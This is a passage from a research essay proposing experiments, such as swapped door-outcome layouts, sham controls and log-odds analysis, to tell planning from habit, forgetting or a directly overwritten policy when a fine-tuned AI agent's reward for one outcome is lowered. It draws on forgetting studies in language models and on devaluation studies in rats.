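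Sentences about, say, hometowns resemble one another, so the model represents them in similar ways. Early in fine-tuning, every new example trains the model towards the same half of the answers. This shifts the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, because they are similar, and answers from the new half then score higher than the right ones. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another. Later, the shared shift starts to obscure the details that the model needs to tell the new people apart, so training reverses it. The slow decline comes from separate changes to individual facts, which are not reversed.

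Palit and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people or real products and their manufacturers, then removed the largest single pattern of change from each weight matrix. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts, pattern removed | New facts recalled | New facts, pattern removed |
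|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, although the edit shows that many were still stored. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared push stays useful and training does not reverse it.

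Devaluation data may be especially prone to this problem. If hundreds of examples all give O1's value as 1, they push the network towards that one answer, and it has little to learn about each example separately. Using questions with many different answers should weaken this push. In the small model, recall of the old facts declined slowly instead of collapsing when the new answers came from both halves.

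The edit itself is an ambiguous test for a devalued agent, because it also removed much of what OLMo had newly learned. In the two-room case, it could restore π(A) by undoing the devaluation.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, though it still causes some. Comparisons between methods suggest that this is because it trains on the model's own answers. In *RL's Razor*, a method that used only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. A method that trained on correct answers and penalised wrong ones, but took them all from elsewhere, did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most settings. Supervised fine-tuning forgot much less when the model wrote new training answers at the start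 of each pass through the data, but having the model write them only once, before training, was not enough to prevent forgetting.

In the same study, KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in language models. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise that divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

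This affects the sham control, which should change the outputs less than the real devaluation does and so cause less forgetting. The sham control may therefore underestimate the forgetting caused by devaluation. A copy trained to change an unrelated value by the same amount would be a better control.

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons understated forgetting because they used old datasets, which the models may already have seen. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy fell 22.5 points, from 62.8% just after training on each task to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. It fell less with two related reinforcement learning methods, by 10.8 points with GRPO (from 59.3% to 48.5%) and 14.2 points with GSPO (from 70.1% to 55.9%).

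The source of the supervised examples also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on examples written by a Qwen model led to much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough suitable examples.

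Training on correct examples can still cause forgetting if the examples favour a particular wording. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all right answers to 2 + 2, but the examples may use one of them more often. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that learning such a preference can make a simple classifier give wrong answers on a task it had mastered. Rewarding only correctness creates no preference and preserves the classifier's accuracy. The proof assumes exact gradients and a classifier that starts with no preference, so it identifies a possible cause of forgetting in language models but doesn't show how much of the forgetting it explains. As a precaution, the experimenter could have the agent write its own devaluation examples and replace them with new ones during training.

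### Checking what the network has lost

The experimenter should run each check on the network before and after the devaluation. Any check that involves training should use a separate copy of the network, so that the training can't repair the one used for the main test.

To test whether the agent can still perform A, the experimenter can offer a different reward for going through door A. The experimenter can tell a language model in its prompt that a prize worth 5 now lies just inside the door, while an agent without a prompt can learn this from a few rewarded trials. If the agent enters the code correctly, it still knows how to perform A. But rewarded trials may teach the agent the code again, so a copy that never learned the code should go through the same trials for comparison. Passing the test doesn't rule out a direct overwrite, which can make an agent less inclined to take A without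 making it less able to. A failure is hard to interpret if the agent never tries the door, because it may have ignored the new reward.

**Can the agent predict where A leads?** A language model can answer this in a fresh conversation. For other agents, the experimenter can read the prediction from the agent's world model, if it has one. With only two doors, guessing is right half the time, so it would help to train the agent on twenty more doors, each with its own outcome, before the devaluation. The experimenter should ask the agent to rank the possible outcomes as well as name one, because Palit and colleagues' model correctly ranked many answers that it couldn't produce. A correct prediction shows that the link between A and its outcome is still stored, but the agent may not use that link when choosing, since models often fail to act on facts they can state.

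**Does the agent recognise O1 elsewhere?** The experimenter can put O1 in an unfamiliar room, describe it in new words, and offer it alongside O2. An agent that identifies O1 and now prefers O2 has attached the lower value to the outcome rather than just to room 1 or a phrase from the retraining. If the agent also values other boxes less than before, it may have learned to dislike boxes in general. This check doesn't show whether the agent thinks of O1 at the doors, where O1 is out of sight.

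**Does brief retraining bring the knowledge back?** This check adapts Zheng and colleagues' design. The experimenter retrains the agent on where ten of the extra doors lead, then asks about the other ten and about A and B. The retraining shouldn't mention A, B, O1 or O2, or show the agent choosing a door. If all the answers it didn't cover return, the agent still had the knowledge but had lost access to it. If only the link from A remains missing, the devaluation probably damaged that link specifically. A copy that never learned the routes should go through the same retraining, to measure how well the agent can do by guessing.

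The choice between the doors after this retraining also helps to tell forgetting from a real change. If π(A) was 0.95 after the devaluation and drops to 0.19 once the agent can again predict where A leads, forgetting had hidden the agent's sensitivity to the devaluation. If π(A) was 0.40 and rises to 0.95, lost access is a likely cause of the earlier drop. But π(A) might also have risen because the retraining weakened the devaluation or partly reversed an overwrite. The experimenter can check whether the devaluation weakened by measuring the value of O1 again.

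Failure to recover is weaker evidence, because a few old examples may not be enough to reverse forgetting. In Palit and colleagues' simplest model, rehearsing 16 of 128 old facts protected recall of the others much better against a temporary collapse than against a slow decline. It raised their lowest recall from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

**Have its internal representations changed?** The experimenter can compare the network's internal activity at the doors before and after retraining, but the size of the change doesn't reliably indicate forgetting. In the small image-classification network from *RL's Razor*, it accounted for only 52 to 55% of the variation in forgetting, and the size of the weight changes accounted for 34 to 58%. Palit and colleagues' results suggest one reason, which is that a large shift can move all the old facts together and leave them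 distinguishable. The experimenter can learn more by checking whether the representations of doors A and B still differ in the same way. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, reports that an automatic method based partly on such comparisons identified the type of forgetting with 86 to 91% accuracy.

Researchers can also look at the circuits in a network that carry out a task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the new task faster than reinforcement learning did, but disrupted these circuits more. If a circuit or representation is intact, the agent is less likely to have lost the knowledge, but it may still not use it at the doors.

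### Restoring the value of O1

One can train O1's reward back up to 4 and see whether the agent returns to door A. If it does, the skill and the link were probably not erased, because training inside room 1 could not have taught the agent either one again. This doesn't settle the matter, since the return doesn't explain why π(A) fell.

In the linear example, the overlap of 0.7 between door A and room 1 was enough to lower π(A) from 0.95 to 0.38. Raising the value of room 1 by 3 raises A by 2.1 and returns π(A) to 0.95. For a lookahead agent, π(A) falls from 0.95 to 0.19 and then returns to 0.95. Both agents choose A less often while O1 is worth little and go back to choosing it when O1 is valuable again, but only the lookahead agent uses the fact that A leads to O1.

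A model can also regain lost access, sometimes without any change in value. When Zheng and colleagues trained a language model on eight tasks one after another, its accuracy on some earlier tasks fell, occasionally to zero, then recovered during later training. An experimenter who restores O1's value should therefore train another copy on unrelated material for just as long. If that copy also returns to A, the higher value isn't needed to explain the recovery.

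A failure to return also doesn't prove that the network has forgotten anything. In the Dyna agent, two replays of the step through door A lowered π(A) to 0.41. If the experimenter switches replay off before restoring O1's reward, π(A) stays at 0.41, even though the agent's skill and its record of the route are intact.

With a language model, the experimenter can leave the devalued weights unchanged and state in the prompt that O1 is worth 4 again. A return to A would then show that the model still has the link from A to O1 and can use it, because the prompt doesn't undo the training. It would not show that the link caused the original drop in choosing A, since an explicit statement about O1 might also outweigh a preference that the retraining had directly overwritten.

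## Which experiment separates sensitivity to the outcome from a directly overwritten policy?

An experimenter can separate sensitivity to the outcome from a directly overwritten policy by teaching two groups of agents the same doors with the outcomes swapped. In group 1, door A leads to O1 and door B to O2. In group 2, A leads to O2 and B to O1. Both groups then go through identical training against O1. If that training affects choices through what the agents learned about where each door leads, group 1 should choose A less often and group 2 should choose B less often. If it directly overwrites the choice of A, both groups should choose A less often.

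The full experiment described here is a proposal. It combines controls that researchers already use, usually a few at a time, on rats, people and networks.

### Setting up the two groups

The experimenter copies one starting network and trains each copy on one layout. Each door opens onto a corridor with a room at its end, so the choice of door comes two steps before the box. O1 and O2 both give a reward of 4, so an agent has no reason to prefer either door and π(A) starts near 0.50. With the earlier rewards of 4 and 2, π(A) would start above 0.9 in group 1 and below 0.1 in group 2, leaving little room for it to rise in group 1 or fall in group 2.

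When rewards are equal, an indifferent agent may choose for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid with two equally short paths to a goal. One path had a key on it that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. In another grid with a useless key, 75% of the model's mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An agent might similarly favour Door A because of its name or colour, so the experimenter should swap the doors' names and appearance for half of the agents.

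Choices near 0.50 are also the easiest for unrelated training to shift. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for everyday prompts on which a public model was split almost evenly between two ordinary words. A copy of the model that had been trained to write code then chose one word for each prompt. Training the public model on 5,664 of these choices raised its score on a programming test to 51.2%, compared with 45.9% after training on the same words paired with the wrong prompts. Neither the prompts nor the words were related to code. The copy's training on code had evidently shifted many near-even choices, and fine-tuning against O1 could likewise shift the choice between the doors as a side effect.

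An agent may also take each door half the time because it does not know where the doors lead. Before devaluing anything, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested whether people could match the images to their rewards, and under a preregistered rule they excluded the 16 of 123 participants who could not. A network should pass a similar test before its retraining. The experimenter should repeat the test afterwards but keep agents that fail it then, since the retraining may have caused them to lose the link between a door and its outcome.

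### Splitting the change in two

Suppose π(A) starts at 0.50 in both groups. It stays there in each group's sham controls, which get the same amount of training in room 1 with O1 still worth 4. After the real devaluation, π(A) falls to 0.20 in group 1 and rises to 0.70 in group 2.

Let d₁ be the change in group 1 minus the change in its sham control, and d₂ the same for group 2. Here d₁ is −0.30 and d₂ is +0.20. The part of the change that follows the outcome from one door to the other is

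$$\frac{d_1 - d_2}{2} = \frac{-0.30 - 0.20}{2} = -0.25,$$

and the part that stays with door A is

$$\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2} = \frac{-0.30 + 0.20}{2} = -0.05.$$

The devaluation therefore took 25 points from whichever door led to O1 and another 5 points from A regardless of where it led. In group 1 both effects lower A, giving −0.30. In group 2 the first effect raises A and the second lowers it, giving +0.25 − 0.05 = +0.20. Group 1 alone would have shown a 30-point drop, with no way to divide it between the two effects.

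Suppose both sham controls had drifted to 0.40. Then d₁ is −0.20 and d₂ is +0.30. The action-bound effect changes from −0.05 to +0.05, but the outcome-following effect is still −0.25 because drift shared by the two groups cancels out of it. The outcome-following effect therefore needs sham controls only if the two groups might drift by different amounts.

Each layout needs its own sham control to remove the effect of mere exposure to O1, because the sham training also takes place in room 1. Extra time there could refresh an agent's memory of the room or make the room more familiar, and so make the door to it more attractive. That door is A in group 1 and B in group 2, so exposure alone could produce an effect that follows the outcome.

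### Measuring the change in log-odds

Comparing changes in probability can mislead when agents have different starting probabilities, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better scale, with 0 corresponding to p = 0.50. For an agent that follows the softmax rule, the log-odds of choosing A equal β(Q(A) − Q(B)), so a given change in value shifts them by the same amount whatever the starting probability.

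Suppose π(A) had started at 0.95 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 2, and a pure direct overwrite lowered the log-odds of A by 1.5 in both. π(A) would fall to 0.81 in group 1 and 0.01 in group 2. In probabilities, these drops of 14 and 4 points give an outcome-following effect of −0.05, although the overwrite did not depend on the outcomes. In log-odds, the effect is 0.

In the main example, the log-odds move from 0 to −1.39 in group 1 and to +0.85 in group 2. The outcome-following effect is −1.12 and the action-bound effect is −0.27, so the conclusion is the same on both scales.

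Log-odds become infinite if an agent never chooses A. In many networks the experimenter can avoid this by reading π(A) directly from the output instead of counting choices. This doesn't work for a language model that reasons in writing first, because by the time it answers, almost all the probability is on one answer, so Arghal and colleagues counted actions over repeated runs. Adding half a choice to each door's count keeps the log-odds finite.

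### Training enough separate agents

Testing one frozen network a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that network but doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark. They trained each combination of model and dataset once, so their intervals reflect only the variation from sampling test questions.

The statistical analysis could follow Schulz (2026), *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, which compared pairs of copies of a small language model. In one experiment, both copies in each pair trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's came regardless of the answers. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers later learned a new task faster in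 all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.71 to 9.45).

Each pair counted as one observation. In a related experiment, Schulz trained eight more starting networks, ran three pairs from each, and counted each starting network as one observation. The swap experiment should do the same, combining the results from both layouts and their sham controls into one outcome-following effect per starting network.

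Schulz also used a sign-flip test, which measures how often randomly reversing the signs of the effects would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. With n observations, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.06 for five starting networks, 0.03 for six and 0.008 for eight. An experiment with five therefore can't reach the usual 5% level, however consistent its results are.

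The experiment needs several versions of the devaluation data too, because a single set might have an odd effect. Zhang and colleagues built five sets of prompts, each with its own coding model, and trained three students on each set. All 15 students did better than their controls.

The main finding of Schulz implies that a network's history of rewards can change how fast it learns next. If one layout is harder to learn, the two groups may learn the lower value of O1 at different speeds even though their retraining is identical. The experimenter should therefore compare the value of O1 in both groups when the weights are frozen.

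### Keeping the doors out of the retraining

Removing every mention of the start room and the doors from the retraining data takes careful screening. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) fine-tuned small coding models to repair their own errors and searched the training data for function names, task identifiers and other details that could give away test answers. Searching for names isn't enough for the doors, because a phrase like "the way in on the left" also refers to a door.

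The swap gives some protection if the fine-tuning text accidentally mentions a door. Both groups read the same text, so a sentence that criticizes door A should reduce choices of A in both and appear as an action-bound effect. The swap doesn't protect against sentences that identify a door by where it leads, such as "avoid anything that takes you to O1", because they train the upstream action in both groups and the resulting change follows the outcome.

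The experimenter should also remove the steps that begin in the start room from each group's replay buffer and keep the rest. Group 1's buffer contains steps from door A towards room 1, and group 2's contains steps from door B, so replaying them can produce an outcome-following effect.

Agents tend to forget less when they write their own training examples, but agents from the two groups would write different ones, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that even ordinary word choices could then carry traces of each agent's layout. As a compromise, the starting network can write one set of examples for both groups before it learns either layout. For agents trained by trial and error, the experimenter can record one set of episodes in room 1 and train both groups on the recording, much as Schulz fixed the answers in advance.

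### Training on other outcomes

A sham control may change the network much less than the real devaluation does. The coding experiment in *Form, Not Content?* used a stronger control, training placebo copies on 1,964 examples that matched the real ones in number and form but attached the content to the wrong tasks.

To reveal any general reluctance to act, the experimenter also devalues a third outcome, O3, that lies behind neither door. If O3 gives 3.5, the experimenter lowers it to 2.5 in another copy of each agent, using the same sentences or episodes with O3 in place of O1. *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* included a similar group, in which rats ate their fill of a food not used in training. The study attributed the loss of one effect of food cues to satiety alone.

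Another copy of each agent should have O2 devalued instead, as *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats* devalued sucrose and pellets in separate tests. Group 1 should now shift from B to A, and group 2 from A to B. This control changes the retraining but keeps the routes the same, the reverse of the swap. If only the O1 examples have an effect, something about those examples is probably responsible.

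Raising O1 from 4 to 5 should make the model choose the door that leads to it more often. As in Rescorla's experiment with a sweetened drink, an increase in choices helps to rule out damage and sluggishness, but overlap could also cause that increase.

The design requires ten networks per starting network, one for each combination of two layouts and five treatments (O1 lowered, O2 lowered, O3 lowered, O1 raised, or a sham). Eight starting networks would require 80. This is practical for a language model if each copy stores only a small set of added weights, a common method of fine-tuning.

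### Matching the size of the change

These comparisons are fairer when each kind of training changes the network about equally. Zhang and colleagues report that the signal in unrelated choices grew with the strength of the coding model's update, so a devaluation that changes the weights twice as much as its control could have larger side effects for that reason alone. The experimenter can measure how much each copy's answers to neutral questions have changed and adjust the length of training until the amounts match. The weights may still have changed by different amounts, so both measurements are worth reporting.

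Saving each network at several points during the retraining shows how the effect grows, with almost no extra work. In an agent that plans all the way to the box, the log-odds of the door to O1 should fall by 0.66 when O1's value has fallen by 0.5, by 1.33 when it has fallen by 1, and by 2.66 when it has fallen by 2. Continuing the retraining after O1's value stops falling is also useful, because a planner's choices should then stop changing, while forgetting and general drift may keep growing.

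Testing choices at several distances from O1 also helps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner's response shrinks by a tenth with every extra step. An agent that looks only two steps ahead responds at two steps but not at three, unless its stored values have also changed. The effect of a direct overwrite depends instead on how closely the choice resembles room 1. The experimenter can separate resemblance from distance by making a distant door look like room 1 and a nearby one look quite different.

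### Confirming that the agent now avoids O1

The retraining may have failed to lower the value of O1, so the experimenter should check by offering the agent a choice between O1 and O3 in an unfamiliar room. The agent should prefer O1 when O1 gives 4, and O3 when O1 gives 3.

The size of the effect also needs a yardstick. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use the abilities they have. They first tested the parts of a task separately, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, and calculated how well a model would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Their score is

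$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}.$$

Most of the eight models scored below 1. They measured blocks less carefully when measuring was only one step in building a tower.

A similar ratio would work for the doors. Suppose the experimenter tells sham copies in the prompt that O1 now gives 3, and π(A) becomes 0.10 in group 1 and 0.90 in group 2. Telling them then has an outcome-following effect of −2.20 in log-odds, and the retraining effect of −1.12 is 51% of that. A ratio near zero would be much better evidence of a habit than a small effect alone, provided the agent also avoids O1 and knows where the doors lead. Everitt and colleagues note that one of their other measures, the number of repeated measurements, can't be used to distinguish persistence from a model being stuck in a loop. Giving the agent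 one choice per fresh episode avoids that problem at the doors.

### When learning the route creates the overlap

If the swap produces a large outcome-following effect and no action-bound effect, the effect must depend on the contingency, since only the layout differs between the groups. But the agent may still not have considered any consequences when it chose a door. Learning that A leads to O1 can make a network represent the two in similar ways, and training against O1 then makes the agent less likely to choose A as well. The same happens to B in group 2, where B leads to O1.

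Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, observed representations becoming more alike in this way. They trained networks on stored play from two Atari games and tracked the dot product between each network's features for consecutive steps. Under Q-learning, the dot product kept rising even after the average predicted value had settled. It stayed low both when the network learned directly from the rewards that followed each step and under a form of TD learning that used only the next actions recorded in the data.

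Kumar and colleagues explain the rise mathematically. In networks with far more weights than data, noise in TD training favours solutions in which the gradients for consecutive steps point the same way. K measures this agreement between gradients, so ordinary training on the route could increase the overlap between a door and what follows it.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Bengio and colleagues that Q-learning updates had little effect on the errors at neighbouring moments. But the two groups measured different things, and a dot product can also rise because the features have grown larger, even if their directions are no more alike. Acquired overlap should therefore be measured in each agent.

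An effect that comes from acquired overlap still counts as downstream sensitivity. A large K doesn't rule out planning, because a planner's choice in the start room depends on the weights that store the value of O1. Planning and acquired overlap look the same at the moment of retraining, and we can tell them apart only when something about the route changes.

The same difficulty arises with rats. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, rats first learned that one cue preceded another, and later that the second cue signalled food. The experimenters then paired the food with illness for some of the rats. These rats responded less to the first cue than rats that had received the food and the illness separately, even though food had never followed that cue. They may have worked out during the test that the first cue would eventually lead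 to the food, or the two cues may have become so closely linked that whatever the rats learned about one applied to the other.

The experimenter could test for acquired overlap by adding doors C and D, both leading to room 1, and making the agent use C nine times as often as D. Once O1 loses value, a planner that has learned both routes should avoid C and D equally. If overlap grows with practice, the agent's use of C should fall further than its use of D. The experimenter also has to check that the agent has learned where D leads, because otherwise the difference could come from poor learning of that route.

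### New routes and changed routes

A cleaner test uses a route that the agent learns only after the devaluation. The experimenter retrains the agent against O1 and then shows it that a new door, E, leads to the corridor before room 1. The agent never receives a reward for using E. If it avoids E at its first free choice, the retraining can't have lowered its preference for E because of where E leads, since the agent learned that only afterwards. The retraining might still have lowered that preference if E resembles something in the retraining data, so for half of the agents E should lead to room 2 instead.

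Avoiding E shows that the agent can combine a new link with a value it already holds, but it could do this without planning. While learning the new link, the network may come to represent E much as it represents the corridor, which already has a low value. With a language model, the experimenter can describe the new door in the prompt without changing the weights.

Changing where an old door leads is a more demanding test. After the value of O1 has fallen to 3, the experimenter swaps the far ends of the corridors, so that door A leads to O2 in group 1. The agent learns this in episodes that start in the corridors and end as it enters a room, before it reaches a box. A planner in group 1 now values A at 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and B at 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so π(A) rises from 0.21 to 0.79.

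An agent that relied on acquired overlap has no such reason to return. Its retraining lowered A when A led to O1, and the new experience in the corridors never involved the doors. The successor representation also fails, because its counts for the doors are out of date. Failing this test therefore doesn't mean the agent ignored the outcome. Passing doesn't require full planning, since an agent that updates the corridors' values needs only one step of lookahead to choose correctly. The replay buffer must again leave out steps from the start room, or replay could correct the doors' stored values.

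### Intervening inside the network

Sometimes we can't tell from behaviour which of two explanations is right. Schulz and Scheuber describe a case from research on learned helplessness, in which animals that can't control electric shocks later fail to escape from shocks they could end. One theory was that the animals had learned that nothing they did would help. Another was that passivity is the default response to long shocks and that having control teaches an animal to overcome it. Both theories fitted the behaviour for decades. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could end their shocks. A day later these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as only the second theory predicted.

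Researchers have used similar interventions on habits. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to keep pressing for a devalued food when researchers disrupt the prefrontal cortex, and to press less when researchers disrupt the dopamine supply to the striatum.

In a network, the most useful place to intervene is the internal signal that represents O1's value at the moment of choice. The experimenter freezes a devalued agent from group 1, puts it in the start room, and restores only that signal. If the choice depends on the signal, the agent should return to door A at once. If retraining directly lowered the value of choosing door A, restoring the signal should make little difference.

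This is easiest in an agent with a separate reward predictor, like the modified Dreamer that Alver and colleagues built. The experimenter can replace the reward predictor with the one from the sham copy and leave everything else unchanged. The actor, which learned its choices earlier, would keep avoiding A, whereas a planner that uses the reward predictor would go back to it.

Language models have no such separate part. Arghal and colleagues tried to change GPT-OSS-20B's moves by replacing its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This worked only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. At positions where they could read information about the grid from the model's activity, replacing the activity in a single layer had no effect. So if restoring the value of O1 fails to change the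 choice of door, the intervention may have been too weak.

The experimenter could also prevent the overlap from forming. DR3 penalizes large dot products between the features of consecutive steps during training, and it improved performance in several sets of tasks. If agents trained with this penalty could still identify where the doors led but no longer showed the outcome-following effect, shared features would probably be the cause of the effect in agents trained without it.

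### Predicted results

The experimenter should write down what each explanation predicts before running the tests, as Schulz and Scheuber do for two accounts of compulsive behaviour. The predictions below use the softmax rule with β = 1.64. Both groups start at 0.50, and the value of O1 falls from 4 to 3. Each cell gives π(A) among agents that choose a door, for group 1 and then group 2. Any overlap is 0.7. A real network may combine several of these explanations.

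| Explanation | O1 lowered | O1 raised to 5 instead | O1 lowered, then corridors exchanged | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.21 | Restoring the signal for O1's value restores the choice |
| Stored values without replay | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | The agent avoids O1 but changes doors only after new trips through them |
| Stored values with extensive replay | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.79 | The effect disappears when the buffer leaves out the start room |
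| Successor representation | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.79 | The effect survives without replay |
| Overlap because A looks like room 1 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.24, 0.24 | The effect moves to B when the doors exchange appearances |
| Overlap acquired by learning the route | 0.24, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.76 | The effect may be larger on routes with more practice |
| General suppression | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | The agent declines both doors more often, also after O3 is lowered |
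| Forgetting where the doors lead | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | The agent can't predict the outcomes, possibly also after O3 is lowered |

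## Does persistence after devaluation show that a means has become an end?

Persistence alone doesn't show that a means has become an end. Suppose retraining has lowered the reward for O1 from 4 to 1, the agent prefers O2 when offered a choice between them elsewhere, and it can still predict where each door leads. It could keep choosing door A for at least three reasons.

Choosing A may be a habit that the start room triggers. The agent may instead value being in room 1 for its own sake. Or it may know that A leads to O1 and that O1 is now worth little, but still choose between the doors using an old value for A. Only an agent that values room 1 for its own sake has turned a means into an end, and it can still be an excellent planner.

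Suppose entering room 1 is worth 2 to the agent, in addition to the value of what is in the box. With the usual discount factor of 0.9, door A is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 before the retraining and 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 after, while door B stays at 1.8. Under the softmax rule with β = 1.64, π(A) falls only from 0.998 to 0.86, so the devaluation seems to have had little effect.

In log-odds, however, the fall is 4.43, from 6.23 to 1.80. A lookahead agent that cares only about the boxes shows the same fall, from 2.95 to −1.48. The first agent has therefore responded fully to the lower value of O1 but has another reason to enter room 1. A habit or an outdated value would produce no shift. The experimenter should therefore measure how far the log-odds move as well as which door the agent prefers.

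### A new way into room 1

The most direct test of whether the agent values room 1 is to offer it a new route there. After the devaluation, the experimenter puts the agent in an unfamiliar place with two new doors, E into room 1 and F into room 2. The agent learns where they lead but never gets a reward for using them. If it values room 1, it should choose E. A habit of choosing A doesn't favour either door. An agent with an outdated value for A has no old value for E, so it has to use what it knows about the rooms and should choose F.

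In a stricter version, the experimenter removes both boxes and makes sure the agent knows the rooms are empty. Then only an agent that values room 1 itself has a reason to prefer E.

To tell a habit from an outdated value, the experimenter can raise the reward for O2 and take the agent through door B a few times. An agent that still values A at 3.6 will prefer B once O2 gives more than 4, since 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The reward at which it switches shows how much it still values A. A value-free habit doesn't depend on the reward, although the trips could build a habit of choosing B. A control copy of the agent should therefore make the same trips with the reward for O2 still at 2.

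| Why the agent keeps choosing A | π(A) after devaluation | π(E) | π(E) with both boxes gone | Reward for O2 above which it prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Room 1 is worth 2 to it | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| Outdated value for A | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 4 |

The prediction of 0.50 for a habit assumes that the agent has only habits. An agent could also act from habit at the old doors and plan at the new ones, and would then choose F.

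Changing the surroundings is another way to test for a habit. Turner and Balleine's rats pressed the lever that matched the current signal much more than the other lever, even in extinction. If a network chooses A out of a habit tied to the look of the start room, moving both doors to a different-looking room should weaken that habit. If the network's goal is instead to be in room 1, it should still choose A, provided it recognises the door.

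If the agent has an outdated value for A, helping it connect what it knows should change its choice. Before it chooses, a language model can write down where each door leads and what is there. Re-tasting the sucrose may have done something similar for the rats that Balleine and colleagues tested.

A common sign of habit in rats could also come from an outdated value. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to a food pressed the lever for it as much as the controls did but visited the food tray less. The study attributes the pressing to habit. The drop in visits confirms that the devaluation worked, but visiting the tray also comes after pressing the lever and closer to the food. The same pattern could therefore arise if the food's lower value had affected the later action but not yet the earlier one.

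### Rats that work for a cue

Psychologists have a version of the new-route test. They pair a cue, such as a light, with food and then see whether an animal will learn a new action that produces only the cue. If it does, the cue is called a conditioned reinforcer.

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement* (2005), Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues trained rats to associate a visual cue with sugar water, then devalued the sugar water by giving the rats an aversion to it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, not just as a means of getting food. Rigoli suggests that this tendency may have evolved because pursuing a reliable subgoal takes much less planning than working out every route to food.

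Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, found the same in 11 rats. They paired a cue with flavoured pellets, then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, until those rats refused them. They then removed the food cup and gave the rats two new actions, one that produced the cue for one second and one that produced a control cue. The rats worked more for the food cue (p = .043), and the aversion had no detectable effect (F < 0.26). The experiment could have missed a moderate effect with so few rats, but control rats in a second experiment behaved the same way. The rats had met the pellets repeatedly while learning the aversion, so a lack of incentive learning probably doesn't explain the result.

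But an animal can also work for a cue because of the particular food it signals. Burke and colleagues showed this by adding a new cue to one that already signalled food, then following the pair with a different flavour that the rats liked equally well. Because the old cue already signalled something just as good, the new cue added only information about which flavour was coming. Five rats worked for the new cue as much as for an ordinary food cue. In related work from the same laboratory, devaluing the food abolished intact rats' pressing for a cue of this kind. Learning a new action to reach room 1 therefore shows that the room is an end only if the agent does so when O1 is worthless or gone.

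A cue may stay attractive after devaluation because its estimated value is out of date. The rats learned about the food after the cue's training had ended, so their experience never corrected the cue's value. The same is true of the corridor behind door A in the two-room case. Its stored value is still 3.6 after the retraining inside room 1, so a new door that opened into this corridor would attract an agent that stores only values. The new door therefore has to open into room 1 itself, where the retraining has corrected the estimate.

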